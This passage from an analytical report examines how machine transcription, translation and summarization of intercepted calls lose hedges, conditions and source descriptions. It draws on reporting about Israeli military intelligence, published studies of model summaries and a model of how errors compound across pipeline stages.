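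The study did not cover Arabic, and all its models had fewer than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so it left out the largest commercial models. There is less evidence for other languages and accents. The Foreign Policy Research Institute article gives two pieces of evidence, neither about intercepts. It cites research in which speech recognizers did 2 to 12 percentage points worse on English accents other than General American, and it quotes NATO's AI translation department as conceding that the software cannot handle the political or historical context of certain texts.

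Work on Arabic in wartime mostly shows what kinds of errors occur. *Replacing the Irreplaceable* (Alfaify, 2025) collects machine translations of posts on X during the Gaza war. The examples include mishandled cultural references, critical errors where the stakes were high, biased renderings and misread handwriting. Alfaify notes that very few studies have looked at machine translation in conflicts. The paper is good evidence that such errors happen, but it cannot show how often, because it is a collection of striking failures. Public posts also lack the noise and half-finished sentences of phone calls.

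Evidence is scarce partly because data is scarce. *DiaSet*, a public collection of conversations in Palestinian Arabic, contains 644,800 tokens, many of them from YouTube interviews. There is little ordinary speech in that dialect for researchers to test models on or for companies to train them on.

### Hedges and negation

The standard measures are poor at showing how often machines lose a "may" or a "not". If a transcript of the man's 14-word remark has "will" instead of "may", the word error rate is one in 14, or about 7%. That mistake could lead to a patrol on Thursday, but the rate would be the same if the transcript had "a road" instead of "the road", which would hardly matter.

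Translation tests have a similar gap. Papi and colleagues chose nine conditions, including accents, names, emotion and noise, but none isolates hedges or negation. A system could drop a third of its speakers' hedges and still score well if it got everything else right. The claim that machine translation makes speakers sound surer than they were therefore rests mainly on how the software works and on individual examples.

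Speakers can express doubt through hesitation as well as words. A man who says "it may, uh, well, it may come" sounds less sure than one who says "it may come", and many systems remove such hesitations. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) examines a related problem. It establishes that hesitations and repetitions carry emotional information, then tests whether translation systems, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, preserve them. The systems that follow instructions were tested with both an ordinary prompt and one that drew attention to the hesitations. An agency could adapt this design by translating the same calls with and without an instruction to keep every expression of doubt, then having linguists count how many remain.

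### The Israeli evidence

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, has used language models on intercepts, and journalists have described the results. Most of the sources who told journalists about errors were anonymous, and none gave an error rate.

The unit's most ambitious project is a large language model for spoken Arabic. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, part of a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, describes a 2024 lecture by an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead. He said that existing models could process only the standard Arabic of newspapers and formal speech. The article also reports that OpenAI had refused the unit direct access to its model, so the unit set out to train its own. The Guardian's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using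 vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (2025) describes the training material as phone conversations and text messages collected in the occupied territories. One source put it at 100 billion words, about 150,000 times the size of *DiaSet*. Three security sources confirmed that the model existed. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the military had started using it.

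According to +972 Magazine, smaller models were already transcribing spoken Arabic and translating it into Hebrew, and commanders in the West Bank could read the results without knowing Arabic or going through the unit's language centers. In the case of the invented intercept, the man's words would reach someone who can order an arrest before any linguist has heard them.

The military also bought commercial tools. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* that it made heavy use of transcription and translation software on Microsoft's cloud service after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The company data they reviewed did not identify the OpenAI models involved, so nobody can connect text that Whisper invented to a particular decision in Gaza.

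The most specific account of a mistranslation comes from an Israeli intelligence officer quoted in the full version of the Associated Press investigation. He said that the Arabic word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade also means "payment". In one case the machine chose the wrong meaning, and the person verifying the translation did not notice at first. The officer happened to be there and caught the error, which could otherwise have put people who had been talking about payments on target lists. He also described targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew, but the article does not give their number or consequences. Khlaaf's retelling of the "payment" case goes further than the officer's account, since in it the word became "payload" and people did go onto a list.

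The same officer described a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which was the only incriminating evidence attached to several people's profiles. It was an exam list with at least 1,000 students' names. The article does not attribute the mistake to translation, and the cause may have been missing context rather than language. An Arabic reader who opened the file could have seen what it was.

A Washington Post investigation, published 14 months into the war, suggests that the problem was wider than one officer's experience. Two former senior military leaders said that an internal audit had found some Arabic-processing systems inaccurate because they did not correctly interpret key slang words and phrases. Two people also said that an audit had found one language tool less accurate than a human officer. The newspaper did not date these audits or describe the software, some of which probably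 predates large language models. The audits are therefore stronger evidence about machine processing of intercepted Arabic in general than about the models of 2026.

One of the newspaper's sources said that Hamas operatives often used "batikh", or watermelon, as a code word for a bomb, and that the system could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. "Watermelon" is a correct translation, so a lower rate of mistranslation would not help. Recognizing the code word requires information about who is speaking and what they have said before.

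A former senior military official also told the Washington Post that reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from a human analyst or an AI system, although an analyst could click through to the underlying information. Another former official doubted that even the person preparing the report knew. If this is accurate, the reports gave commanders no usable provenance and no reason to ask whether anyone had listened to the call.

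The military disputes this overall picture. It told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated Arabic phone conversation used to identify a target, and that its tools produce more targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy". It told the Washington Post that claims its use of AI endangers lives were "off the mark", and told +972 Magazine that professionals oversee a rigorous process to ensure maximum accuracy. It did not answer the Associated Press's detailed questions about commercial products. The officer's story is compatible with the review rule, because someone did review the translation he described.

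Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's Unit 8200 from 2021, had written that technology could replace 80% of foreign-language analysts within five years, and three people told the Washington Post that the unit cut Arabic specialists. The Japan Times reported that by August 2025, military intelligence was planning to rely less on technology and to train people in Yemeni, Iraqi and Gazan dialects. Ynetnews' *'Machines can't replace people'* describes a language school that teaches from freshly intercepted conversations, and JNS's *IDF overhauls Arabic, Islamic training after Oct. 7 failures* reports that even cyber units will study Arabic. The military was responding to its failure to foresee the October 7 attack. That failure had many causes, so the reversal does not measure how well machines translate, but it suggests that the military, which had more experience with the technology than most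 organizations, concluded that it had cut too many linguists.

### What better models would fix

Advocates of fast adoption can fairly object that much of this evidence is out of date. A 2023 system transcribed Koenecke's recordings. The officer who said that models could not process dialect was describing models from the first years of ChatGPT. Papi and colleagues note that language models match or surpass specialized translation software in recent competitions for written text, and conclude that good speech translation needs a language model somewhere in the system. None of these studies includes the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which will probably do considerably better than the published figures on clear recordings in Spanish or French.

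Newer recognizers are not always better. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several on files that contained only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25.2% of the files, Funasr-ASR for 29.3% and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio for 35.5%. The researchers' own system, which they trained to recognize when the signal was too uncertain to transcribe, produced text for 4.5%. They chose the test files themselves, so others may get less impressive results. Still, the comparison suggests that developers can largely stop recognizers from inventing text if they work on it, and that general progress in speech recognition has not solved the problem.

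Agencies may also be able to build better systems than the ones outsiders can test. Public researchers lack a collection of phone calls like Unit 8200's, and a model trained on those calls could understand Palestinian dialects far better than any in the published studies. This would not help much with a language that an agency has only just begun to collect. Intercepted audio may also be worse than anything in the public tests. The published error rates could therefore be too high or too low for an agency's own work.

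Better models should make fewer transcription errors, invent fewer sentences and translate more slang correctly, but they cannot determine what a speaker meant when the words and context leave it ambiguous. If a German speaker says "wenn" and nothing else in the call shows whether he means "if" or "when", the best available translation gives both. A current model can do that if instructed to, but the agency then has to keep both meanings in the gist, which makes the report longer and less decisive.

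## What machine summaries leave out and what they overstate

The next person or program in the pipeline will probably shorten a gist that gives both meanings of "wenn". When models shorten text, they seem to leave things out at least as often as they make things up. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts, in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions but only five hallucinations. It also cites a study of GPT-4's summaries of emergency department visits, in which the gap was much smaller, with 47% containing omissions and 42% containing hallucinations.

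### How a model shortens a text

A language model summarizes a text by writing a new one word by word, as it does when it translates, rather than by cutting sentences from the original. It makes no list of the source's facts to check the summary against unless someone asks for one.

The model also has to select which details to keep, usually without being told what the reader needs the summary for. An officer planning a patrol needs the day of the delivery and the state of the road. An analyst mapping a family network needs the mention of the cousin and may not need the day at all. If the instruction is just "summarize this call", the model will probably report who did what and when, as most summaries do.

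Qualifications are the easiest thing to cut because a sentence still works without them. The man's remark is still good English without "if the road opens", but not without "delivery". A summary can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true to the source. For example, the man might add ten minutes later that his cousin is always wrong about these things. A summary that quotes his remark about the possible delivery but omits the later comment gives the reader a reason to send a patrol and leaves out the reason not to.

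### The invented intercept in eight words

Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations, tells the models in its public test to keep each summary to at most 20% of the source's length. The careful single-source report about the cousin has 43 words, so its summary could have eight. A model might write, "A delivery is expected Thursday, a source said."

| Single-source report | Summary | What the reader loses |
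|---|---|---|
| "In a telephone call" | (nothing) | The fact that this is an intercept |
| "an unidentified man" | "a source" | The warning that nobody knows who he is |
| "his cousin had heard" | (nothing) | The hearsay, which now looks like the man's own knowledge |
| "might arrive" | "is expected" | The doubt |
| "if the road opened" | (nothing) | The condition |
| "He did not say what the delivery was" | (nothing) | The gap, which a reader may now fill with rifles |

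The word limit explains only part of this. "Hearsay: delivery possible Thursday if road opens" has seven words and keeps the hearsay, the doubt and the condition. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in real model output, differences in length did not fully explain why rewritten texts sounded more certain than their sources.

### How researchers score a summary

Faithfulness is the share of a summary's statements that the source supports. Coverage is the share of the source's important facts that the summary contains. The summary "A delivery may come on Thursday" is 100% faithful because the call supports all of it. Suppose five facts in the call matter: a delivery may come, the day is Thursday, it depends on the road, the cousin only heard about it, and nobody said what it was. The summary contains only the first two, so its coverage is 40%. Cossio (2025), in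 *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, separates faithfulness from factuality, which is whether a statement is true in the world. If the cousin is wrong about Thursday, a faithful summary should still repeat his mistake.

Some older measures of summary quality just count matching words, so they can score an overconfident summary above an accurate one. ROUGE-1, in its simplest form, is the share of words in a human-written reference summary that also appear in the machine's version. If the reference is "A delivery may come on Thursday if the road opens", the overconfident "A delivery will come on Thursday when the road opens" has eight of the ten words and scores 80%. The accurate "A shipment might arrive Thursday, provided the route is clear" has three and scores 30%.

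Such scores are even less useful for intelligence reports because the reports resemble one another. Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, had models solve three exercises used to train analysts, each a set of field reports with a plot hidden in them. They compared a model's answer to one exercise with the official solutions to all three. METEOR, a score based on matching words, gave the answer 0.21 against the right solution and 0.20 against the solution to a different exercise. BERTScore, which compares meanings numerically, gave 0.81 against the right solution, 0.80 and 0.81 against the two wrong ones, and 0.79 against random text. ROUGE-1 did better, with 0.34 for the right solution and 0.23 for the closest wrong one. An agency that relied on METEOR or BERTScore could hardly tell whether a summary described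 the right plot.

Most published hallucination rates for summaries measure faithfulness to the source. In Vectara's test, a model summarizes articles and a second model scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with its source. Any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. In late 2025, on more than 7,700 articles, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) gives March 2026 rates of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At those rates, an analyst who read 50 summaries a day would see about five with unsupported content. Newer models can take a while to appear in the results, and those from May 2026 still lacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to the website CodingFleet. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a lower and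 more recent figure for an unreleased model, but that figure is for answers to factual questions, so it can't be compared with these summarization rates.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had a rate of 0.8% on Vectara's older, easier articles, according to an August 2025 copy of the results kept by Ecosyste.ms, but 12.52% in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that FaithJudge uses a judge model guided by hallucinations that people have marked, and that it tests question answering as well as summaries. None of these rates counts omissions, so a model that summarized every call as "Two people spoke on the phone" would have a rate of 0%.

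Coverage is harder to score because someone must first decide what the summary should have contained. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) studies three automatic methods for finding missing information. The first splits texts into single statements and looks for missing ones, the second compares the answers that different texts give to the same questions, and the third asks a language model directly what is missing.

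To find omissions in machine-written summaries, Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician's summary would reflect. For a new patient, the model selects the 100 sentences most likely to belong in the summary, and a language model checks which of them the machine-written summary leaves out. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each summary had an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions confirmed by at least one clinician. The total may be higher because the clinicians reviewed only ten candidates per summary, all from this method, but requiring both to agree would lower the count.

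Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tried a less obvious approach. Their method changes one fact in the source, for example from "Thursday" to "Friday", and measures how much less probable a model then finds the same summary:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

The test compares the average log-probability of a summary's tokens given the original source with the same average given an altered source. If the source says Thursday and the day is altered, a summary that mentions Thursday should become much less probable, while the probability of one that omits the day should hardly change. The researchers tried this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary contained a fact and the other left it out. Of the 80 facts, 24 were qualifications and 20 were quantities.

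Given one summary with the fact and one without, the method ranked them correctly 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. The best of eight existing methods reached 64%, and guessing would give 50%. However, harmless changes of wording also affected the score, and correcting for that cut the result to between 59% and 62%. The method also needs someone to name the fact to look for, so a reviewer who didn't already know about the cousin couldn't use it to discover that the cousin was missing.

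### What drops out

An item's position in a long input can affect whether a model uses it. Yousuf and colleagues gave models short descriptions of people and asked how they might be connected. With two people, a model suggested a link because their names were similar. It stopped suggesting the link when the researchers added two more people, and the position of the names also mattered. Missing such a link matters for intercepts because people use aliases and one Arabic name can have several English spellings. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier, and later ones can handle much longer inputs. But Vectara still found in late 2025 that hallucination rates tended to rise with article length. It did not measure whether omissions also rose.

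A summary may also leave out an item that contradicts the rest. Suppose nine callers say the road will open on Thursday and one says someone has mined it. "Callers expect the road to open on Thursday" fairly describes the majority but omits the warning, and a checker looking for unsupported statements would pass it. Dejl and colleagues say a coverage test should detect underrepresented viewpoints, but they did not test intercepts. A detector that learns from past summaries may not help much, because a warning that appears only once may look unlike anything earlier writers included.

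Asking a second model may not help either. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared four models' answers to questions about research papers on microbes and cancer with experts' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had no hallucinations or distortions in 75 instances, but both omitted information. Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted the most of the four, more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the models tended to omit the same things. If that is also true of intercepts, an agency could compare two models' gists, find that they agree, and still miss the mine.

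The loss of source descriptions is a special problem for intelligence. Suppose two reports, each based on a single caller, mention a Thursday delivery, and both callers heard about it from the same cousin. A summary that reads "two sources report a delivery on Thursday" makes one rumor look confirmed. Each report may have carefully described where the claim came from, but the reader of the summary can't see that. The studies of hospital notes and scientific papers provide little evidence of how often this happens, because those texts mostly come from known professionals describing their own work. An agency would have to measure it on its own reports.

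### What sounds surer or broader than the source

Belem and colleagues measured how often models change the certainty of a claim. They asked models to paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, to rewrite the scientific ones for a newspaper, or to simplify the medical ones for a patient. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which. Its judgments matched the consensus of 129 human raters more closely than a typical rater's did, though the raters often disagreed with one another.

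Five models from different companies changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences they paraphrased, though they weren't asked to shorten or simplify them. Most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to strengthen a claim as to weaken it. In one example, a radiology report listed lung disease as one possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the small model Qwen3 stated it as the cause.

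Larger models had the same problem, though not always in the same direction:

| Model | Science for a newspaper: surer | Science for a newspaper: less sure | Radiology paraphrase: surer | Radiology paraphrase: less sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

The radiology figures are probably the better guide to intercepts. A radiologist writes about one patient and a caller talks about one delivery, and the model has no prior knowledge of either. Journalists also tend to make science sound exciting, and a model asked for a newspaper version may do the same. Summaries of intercepts could still lose more markers of uncertainty than summaries of radiology reports, because intercepts may contain more of them. The radiology reports had 4.84 per 100 words, while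 the cousin remark has three ("heard", "may" and "if") in 14 words. All the texts were in English, and other languages mark doubt differently.

The results were less alarming for whole documents. Models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in 500 academic abstracts, and of only 2% to 5% of the sentences in 800 radiology reports. Belem and colleagues regard this as initial evidence because they had not checked the method against human raters as thoroughly. The figures also cover only claims that appeared in the output, so a doubtful claim that a model dropped would not count as a change in certainty.

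A model can present hearsay as fact in the same way, by replacing markers of uncertainty such as "according to" and "he heard that" with firmer wording. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Gemini model rewrote findings for a newspaper, they often used stronger verbs such as "discovered". If a model changes "his cousin had heard" to "his cousin had learned", the text still names the source but presents a rumor as knowledge.

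A claim can also become too broad. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They collected 4,900 summaries and looked for three changes, each of which has a counterpart in intelligence:

| Change | In a scientific summary | In an invented intelligence summary |
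|---|---|---|
| Some become all | A result for the patients in a trial becomes a claim about patients in general | "Two men from the village carried boxes" becomes "Villagers carry boxes" |
| Past becomes present | Coffee "did not" cause extra heartbeats becomes "does not" | "He was at the depot on Tuesday" becomes "He operates from the depot" |
| Description becomes advice | A diet helped patients becomes doctors should consider it | "Nobody was guarding the road" becomes "Patrols should use the road" |

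Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. After a simple request for a summary, the number was 19 with the older Claude 2, 40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with LLaMA 3.3 70B. For the full articles, the odds of containing a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for machine summaries as for summaries written by experts for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors.

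Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, and some surely were. If coffee did not cause extra heartbeats in a good trial, for example, it probably doesn't now. Changing the past tense to the present is riskier in intelligence because people and weapons move, and the man at the depot on Tuesday may only have been making a delivery.

Nobody has established why models do this. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that human raters, whose preferences companies use in training, favor confident and widely applicable answers. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may give too much weight to scientific claims because they were trained on published papers. Belem and colleagues tested a related idea, that a model strengthens claims it already treats as true, and found no meaningful correlation. That should slightly reassure an agency worried that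 a model's assumptions about a smuggling route will affect its summaries, but the test used scientific claims, not rumors about a route.

### Tests on intelligence-style reports

Two older experiments come closer to intelligence work, although neither used intercepts. *SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that used GPT-4 to write situation reports from news about the war in Ukraine. An expert analyst edited 94 of its summaries until they met professional standards. The analyst left 15% unchanged and mostly added to the rest, with insertions of 49.6% and deletions of 2.3%. More than half of the summaries left out important information, and 18.6% contained inaccurate information. Some of the insertions were the analyst's own conclusions, so the first figure overstates how much the model omitted from its sources.

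The system gave a citation for 97% of its sentences, but an automatic check found that the cited passages fully supported only 69.2%. Gangi Reddy and colleagues did not rigorously assess whether the news outlets were credible, so a reader can follow a citation to the article behind a claim and still not know how much to trust it. The equivalent for an intercept would be a link to a recording with no note that the speaker was repeating a rumor.

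Yousuf and colleagues tested models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on a harder task. One exercise had 41 reports, 25 of them relevant, about three planned attacks. The models listed names, bank accounts and arrests from the reports but did not explain how they were connected. From one subplot, they mentioned a ship called the *Holland Queen* but did not suggest that it might be carrying dangerous cargo. Making that inference is as much analysis as summarizing, but a reader with only the model's summary would have missed the main point of the reports.

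Both results are now mainly of historical interest. Yousuf and colleagues already saw substantial improvement in early tests of OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, and models have advanced a great deal since.

### Better prompts and newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a simple request. The number of broad conclusions rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

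More specific instructions work better. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. These combined instructions reduced the share of newspaper rewrites with changed certainty from 64.3% to 41.9%. They also made strengthening and weakening about equally common. That reduces the average bias but doesn't help much with a particular intercept, because making a firm warning vague can be as harmful as presenting a rumor as a plan.

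The evidence conflicts on whether lowering a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, reduces overstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the lowest setting reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting changed the certainty of more texts, mostly by making them sound more certain. The two studies measured different errors in different models, so an agency can't safely copy a setting from either.

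Newer models have not reliably solved the problem. In the tests by Peters and Chin-Yee, which ended in March 2025, most of the newer models overgeneralized more than the older ones. Belem and colleagues found that some larger models did better than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of newspaper rewrites, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 was no better than its smallest version. Both studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. An agency would still need to test whether those models preserve hedges, since a model can become much better at mathematics without getting better at preserving words like "may".

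Checking each summary against its source looks more promising than prompting the model to be more accurate. Belem and colleagues suggest software that rejects any draft that changes the original's level of certainty. The omission detector that Lin and colleagues built took less than 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents per summary. If costs were similar for phone calls, checking all 10,000 gists in the earlier invented example would cost $300 to $1,300 a day.

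An agency could train such a detector on its old transcripts and the gists that linguists wrote from them. The detector would learn the linguists' habits, good and bad. If they usually left out who had told the speaker something, it would treat the cousin as unimportant and would not flag a summary that omitted him.

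## Whether errors grow as text passes from stage to stage

The error rates in the last two sections each describe a single stage, but an intercept usually passes through several. Suppose transcription keeps a critical fact intact with probability p₁, translation with probability p₂, and so on through n stages. If what happens at one stage has no bearing on what happens at another, the chance that the fact survives all of them is the product:

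P(intact) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

No agency has published figures to put into this formula, so the ones below are illustrative. They follow 40 critical facts through four stages.

| Stage | Chance of keeping a fact intact | Facts still intact, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 0.97 | 38.8 |
| Translation | 0.95 | 36.9 |
| Single-source report | 0.93 | 34.3 |
| Analytic product | 0.97 | 33.3 |

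Every stage keeps at least 93% of the facts it receives, but a fact's chance of surviving all the stages is only about 83%, so about 7 of the 40 facts reach the reader damaged. The man's remark about his cousin contains five facts that matter, and the chance that all five survive is only about 40% (0.83 to the fifth power).

The formula also helps in deciding whether to merge stages. Transcription and translation together keep about 92% of facts (0.97 × 0.95), so a system that goes straight from audio to English is an improvement only if it keeps more than that. It may not, since two-step systems were the most reliable overall in the speech translation tests described earlier.

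### When failures fall on the same facts

Errors at different stages are rarely independent, so several errors together may lose only one fact. If a man mumbles a slang word for a weapon, for example, the speech recognizer may mishear it, the translator may not know it, and the person writing the summary may cut it because the sentence makes no sense.

In the best case, given the rates in the table, all failures fall on the same facts. The share of facts that survive then equals the rate of the worst stage, 0.93, and about 3 of the 40 facts are damaged. In the worst case, no two failures fall on the same fact, so the failure rates add up to 18% and about 7 facts are damaged. The product of the survival rates is close to this worst case. Actual survival could still be lower than the product if the agency measured each stage on clean input. For example, a translator that keeps 95% of facts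 from a linguist's transcript may keep fewer from a machine transcript.

When stages tend to fail on the same facts, more facts survive on average, but the losses are concentrated in those facts. Suppose 8 of the 40 facts are hard, and each of four stages keeps 99% of the easy facts and 79% of the hard ones, which averages 95% across the 40. About 34 facts survive, including only 3 of the 8 hard ones, compared with 33 if every fact had the same 95% chance at each stage.

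Hedges and source descriptions seem to be among the harder details to preserve. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had models summarize workplace conversations for another model to act on. They tracked ordinary facts, such as times and decisions, and the phrases that qualified those facts or limited their use, such as hedges like "not confirmed", statements of who had said something, and instructions about who could see the information. A judge model scored each phrase from 1 (fully preserved) to 0 (gone). The average was about 0.80 with no length limit and about 0.57 with a 25-word limit, while the score for ordinary facts stayed near the maximum. The study focused on privacy instructions, and its averages do not separate them from hedges. Still, if a hedge had an 80% chance of surviving each of four stages, it would reach the end only 41% of the time.

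*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of whether failures are independent. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and ran each question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The estimates for the same five models averaged 85.8%.

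Because of that gap, testing a model once on each type of call overstates how reliably it will handle repeated calls. But the gap is much smaller than it would be if failures were independent. In that case, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row only about 60% of the time. The real figure is higher because a model gets some questions wrong on every try but never gets most of them wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

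Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. Where at least three models failed within a group of variants, the hardest variant accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random variant. An agency that uses one company's model to translate and another's to summarize should therefore expect some of the two models' failures to coincide. The exam can't be used to estimate how many, because its questions are puzzles, most of the wrong answers involved images, and the researchers kept only questions that earlier models had sometimes failed.

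### Why a later stage cannot recover what it never received

The multiplication formula has no term for repair. Whether a later stage can repair a fact depends on what it has to work with, and a result from information theory called the data processing inequality sets the limit. Let X be what the man meant, T the translation, and S a summary that a model writes from T alone. Then:

I(X; S) ≤ I(X; T)

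I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing tells you about another. In words, the summary cannot tell you more about what the man meant than the translation did. The reason is that S depends on X only through T, which gives

I(X; T) = I(X; S) + I(X; T | S)

The last term is what the translation would add for someone who already has the summary. It cannot be negative, so the summary can at best match the translation.

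If the man's "wenn" is equally likely to mean "if" or "when" before anyone listens to the call, learning which he meant gives one bit of information. A translator that always writes "when" passes on zero bits, and no later model can recover the bit from the text. If the translator is right 90% of the time, about 0.53 bits get through. If the summarizer then copies the word correctly 90% of the time, about 0.32 bits are left. The summary has the right word 82% of the time, slightly more than 0.9 × 0.9, because in 1% of cases the summarizer's mistake undoes the translator's.

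The inequality limits information, not correctness, so later stages can still repair some errors. If a recognizer outputs "if the rode opens", a translator can correct "rode" to "road" because the rest of the sentence still identifies the word. A model might also change "when" back to "if" because roads in that region are often closed. That change could well be right, but the model would make it even if the man had meant "when". The correction is based on general information about roads and adds no information about the call.

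The limit no longer applies once the summarizer can consult the recording, because S then depends directly on X. A second source also removes the limit, as when a satellite image of a road crew at work contains information about Thursday that was not in the call.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a way to measure the value of access to the original. An ideal reader with a question Q who gets a summary S instead of the full record R loses I(Q; R | S), the information about Q that is in the record but not in the summary. Unlike an ideal reader, a real model can fail more often as its input grows, so the paper separates the harm a summary does by leaving things out from the benefit of its being shorter. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) draws a related distinction between information that a message loses and information that arrives but that the receiving model fails to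 use, as could happen if an analyst's chatbot had the whole transcript but missed the cousin.

Whether a stage passes on its uncertainty also matters. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) proves, for an artificial task, that agents who exchange probabilities can reach the best possible estimate together, while agents who exchange only their decisions can get stuck. In one worked case, the decision they got stuck on differed from the best one a quarter of the time. Hedges in reports work in much the same way. An analyst who receives "perhaps 40%" can combine it with other evidence, but one who receives "delivery not expected" cannot tell whether the writer was almost sure or nearly undecided.

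### Repeated translation and rephrasing

Several research groups have run language models in chains, as in the children's game of telephone, with each output becoming the next input. Most of these chains are far longer than any intelligence pipeline, so the early steps are the most relevant.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, translated short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times, using small models with seven to nine billion parameters. They took 150 texts each from news articles, book summaries and film scripts, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the statements in each version against the original. Accuracy fell slowly when the other language was French or German. On news articles, it fell roughly five times as fast with Thai as with French. In one Thai chain, a story about a lorry driver whose load of slabs wrecked a passing car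 was almost unchanged after two rounds. By the tenth, it had become a story about a bus that was fined because a rock had come loose from it.

Longer routes were much worse. When each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German before returning to English, the original supported about 5% of the statements after ten rounds. That is 50 translations, so the result is weak evidence about a pipeline with one. The damage also depended heavily on the language and the settings, which is a more useful finding. In a test with French and the model's temperature set close to zero, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, which means that the model had stopped adding errors, not that it had corrected the early ones. Stricter instructions also helped.

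Adding a different model to the chain had mixed effects. With Thai, alternating between Llama and Mistral did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone, so the stronger model limited the damage from the weaker one but didn't undo it. With French, the mixture did slightly worse than either model alone.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts. They tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were, but did not check facts. The texts drifted toward values typical of the model and the task. Rephrasing caused the least drift, and asking the model to continue the text caused the most. The result of a single step often predicted poorly where a chain would end up. This suggests that an agency would be safer giving narrow instructions at every stage than open ones, and that it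 should test the whole pipeline rather than each model separately.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news article containing 26 pieces of information and told Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass the important parts on to the next AI agent. They repeated this for 100 steps in each of 100 separate chains and counted the items that survived. The number fell to about nine within 20 steps and then hardly changed. Names and places tended to survive, while quotations, evidence and hedges tended to be lost. When the researchers finally asked the model to rewrite the text for a human reader, the average went from 8.7 items to 8.8, as expected from the data processing inequality.

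In a separate experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started chains from texts that expressed different degrees of certainty, and the texts converged on moderate confidence. This suggests that pipelines don't always make claims sound surer. A rumor and a firm warning passed through such a chain would both end up sounding like a typical cautious assessment, and a reader could no longer tell which one had started as the rumor.

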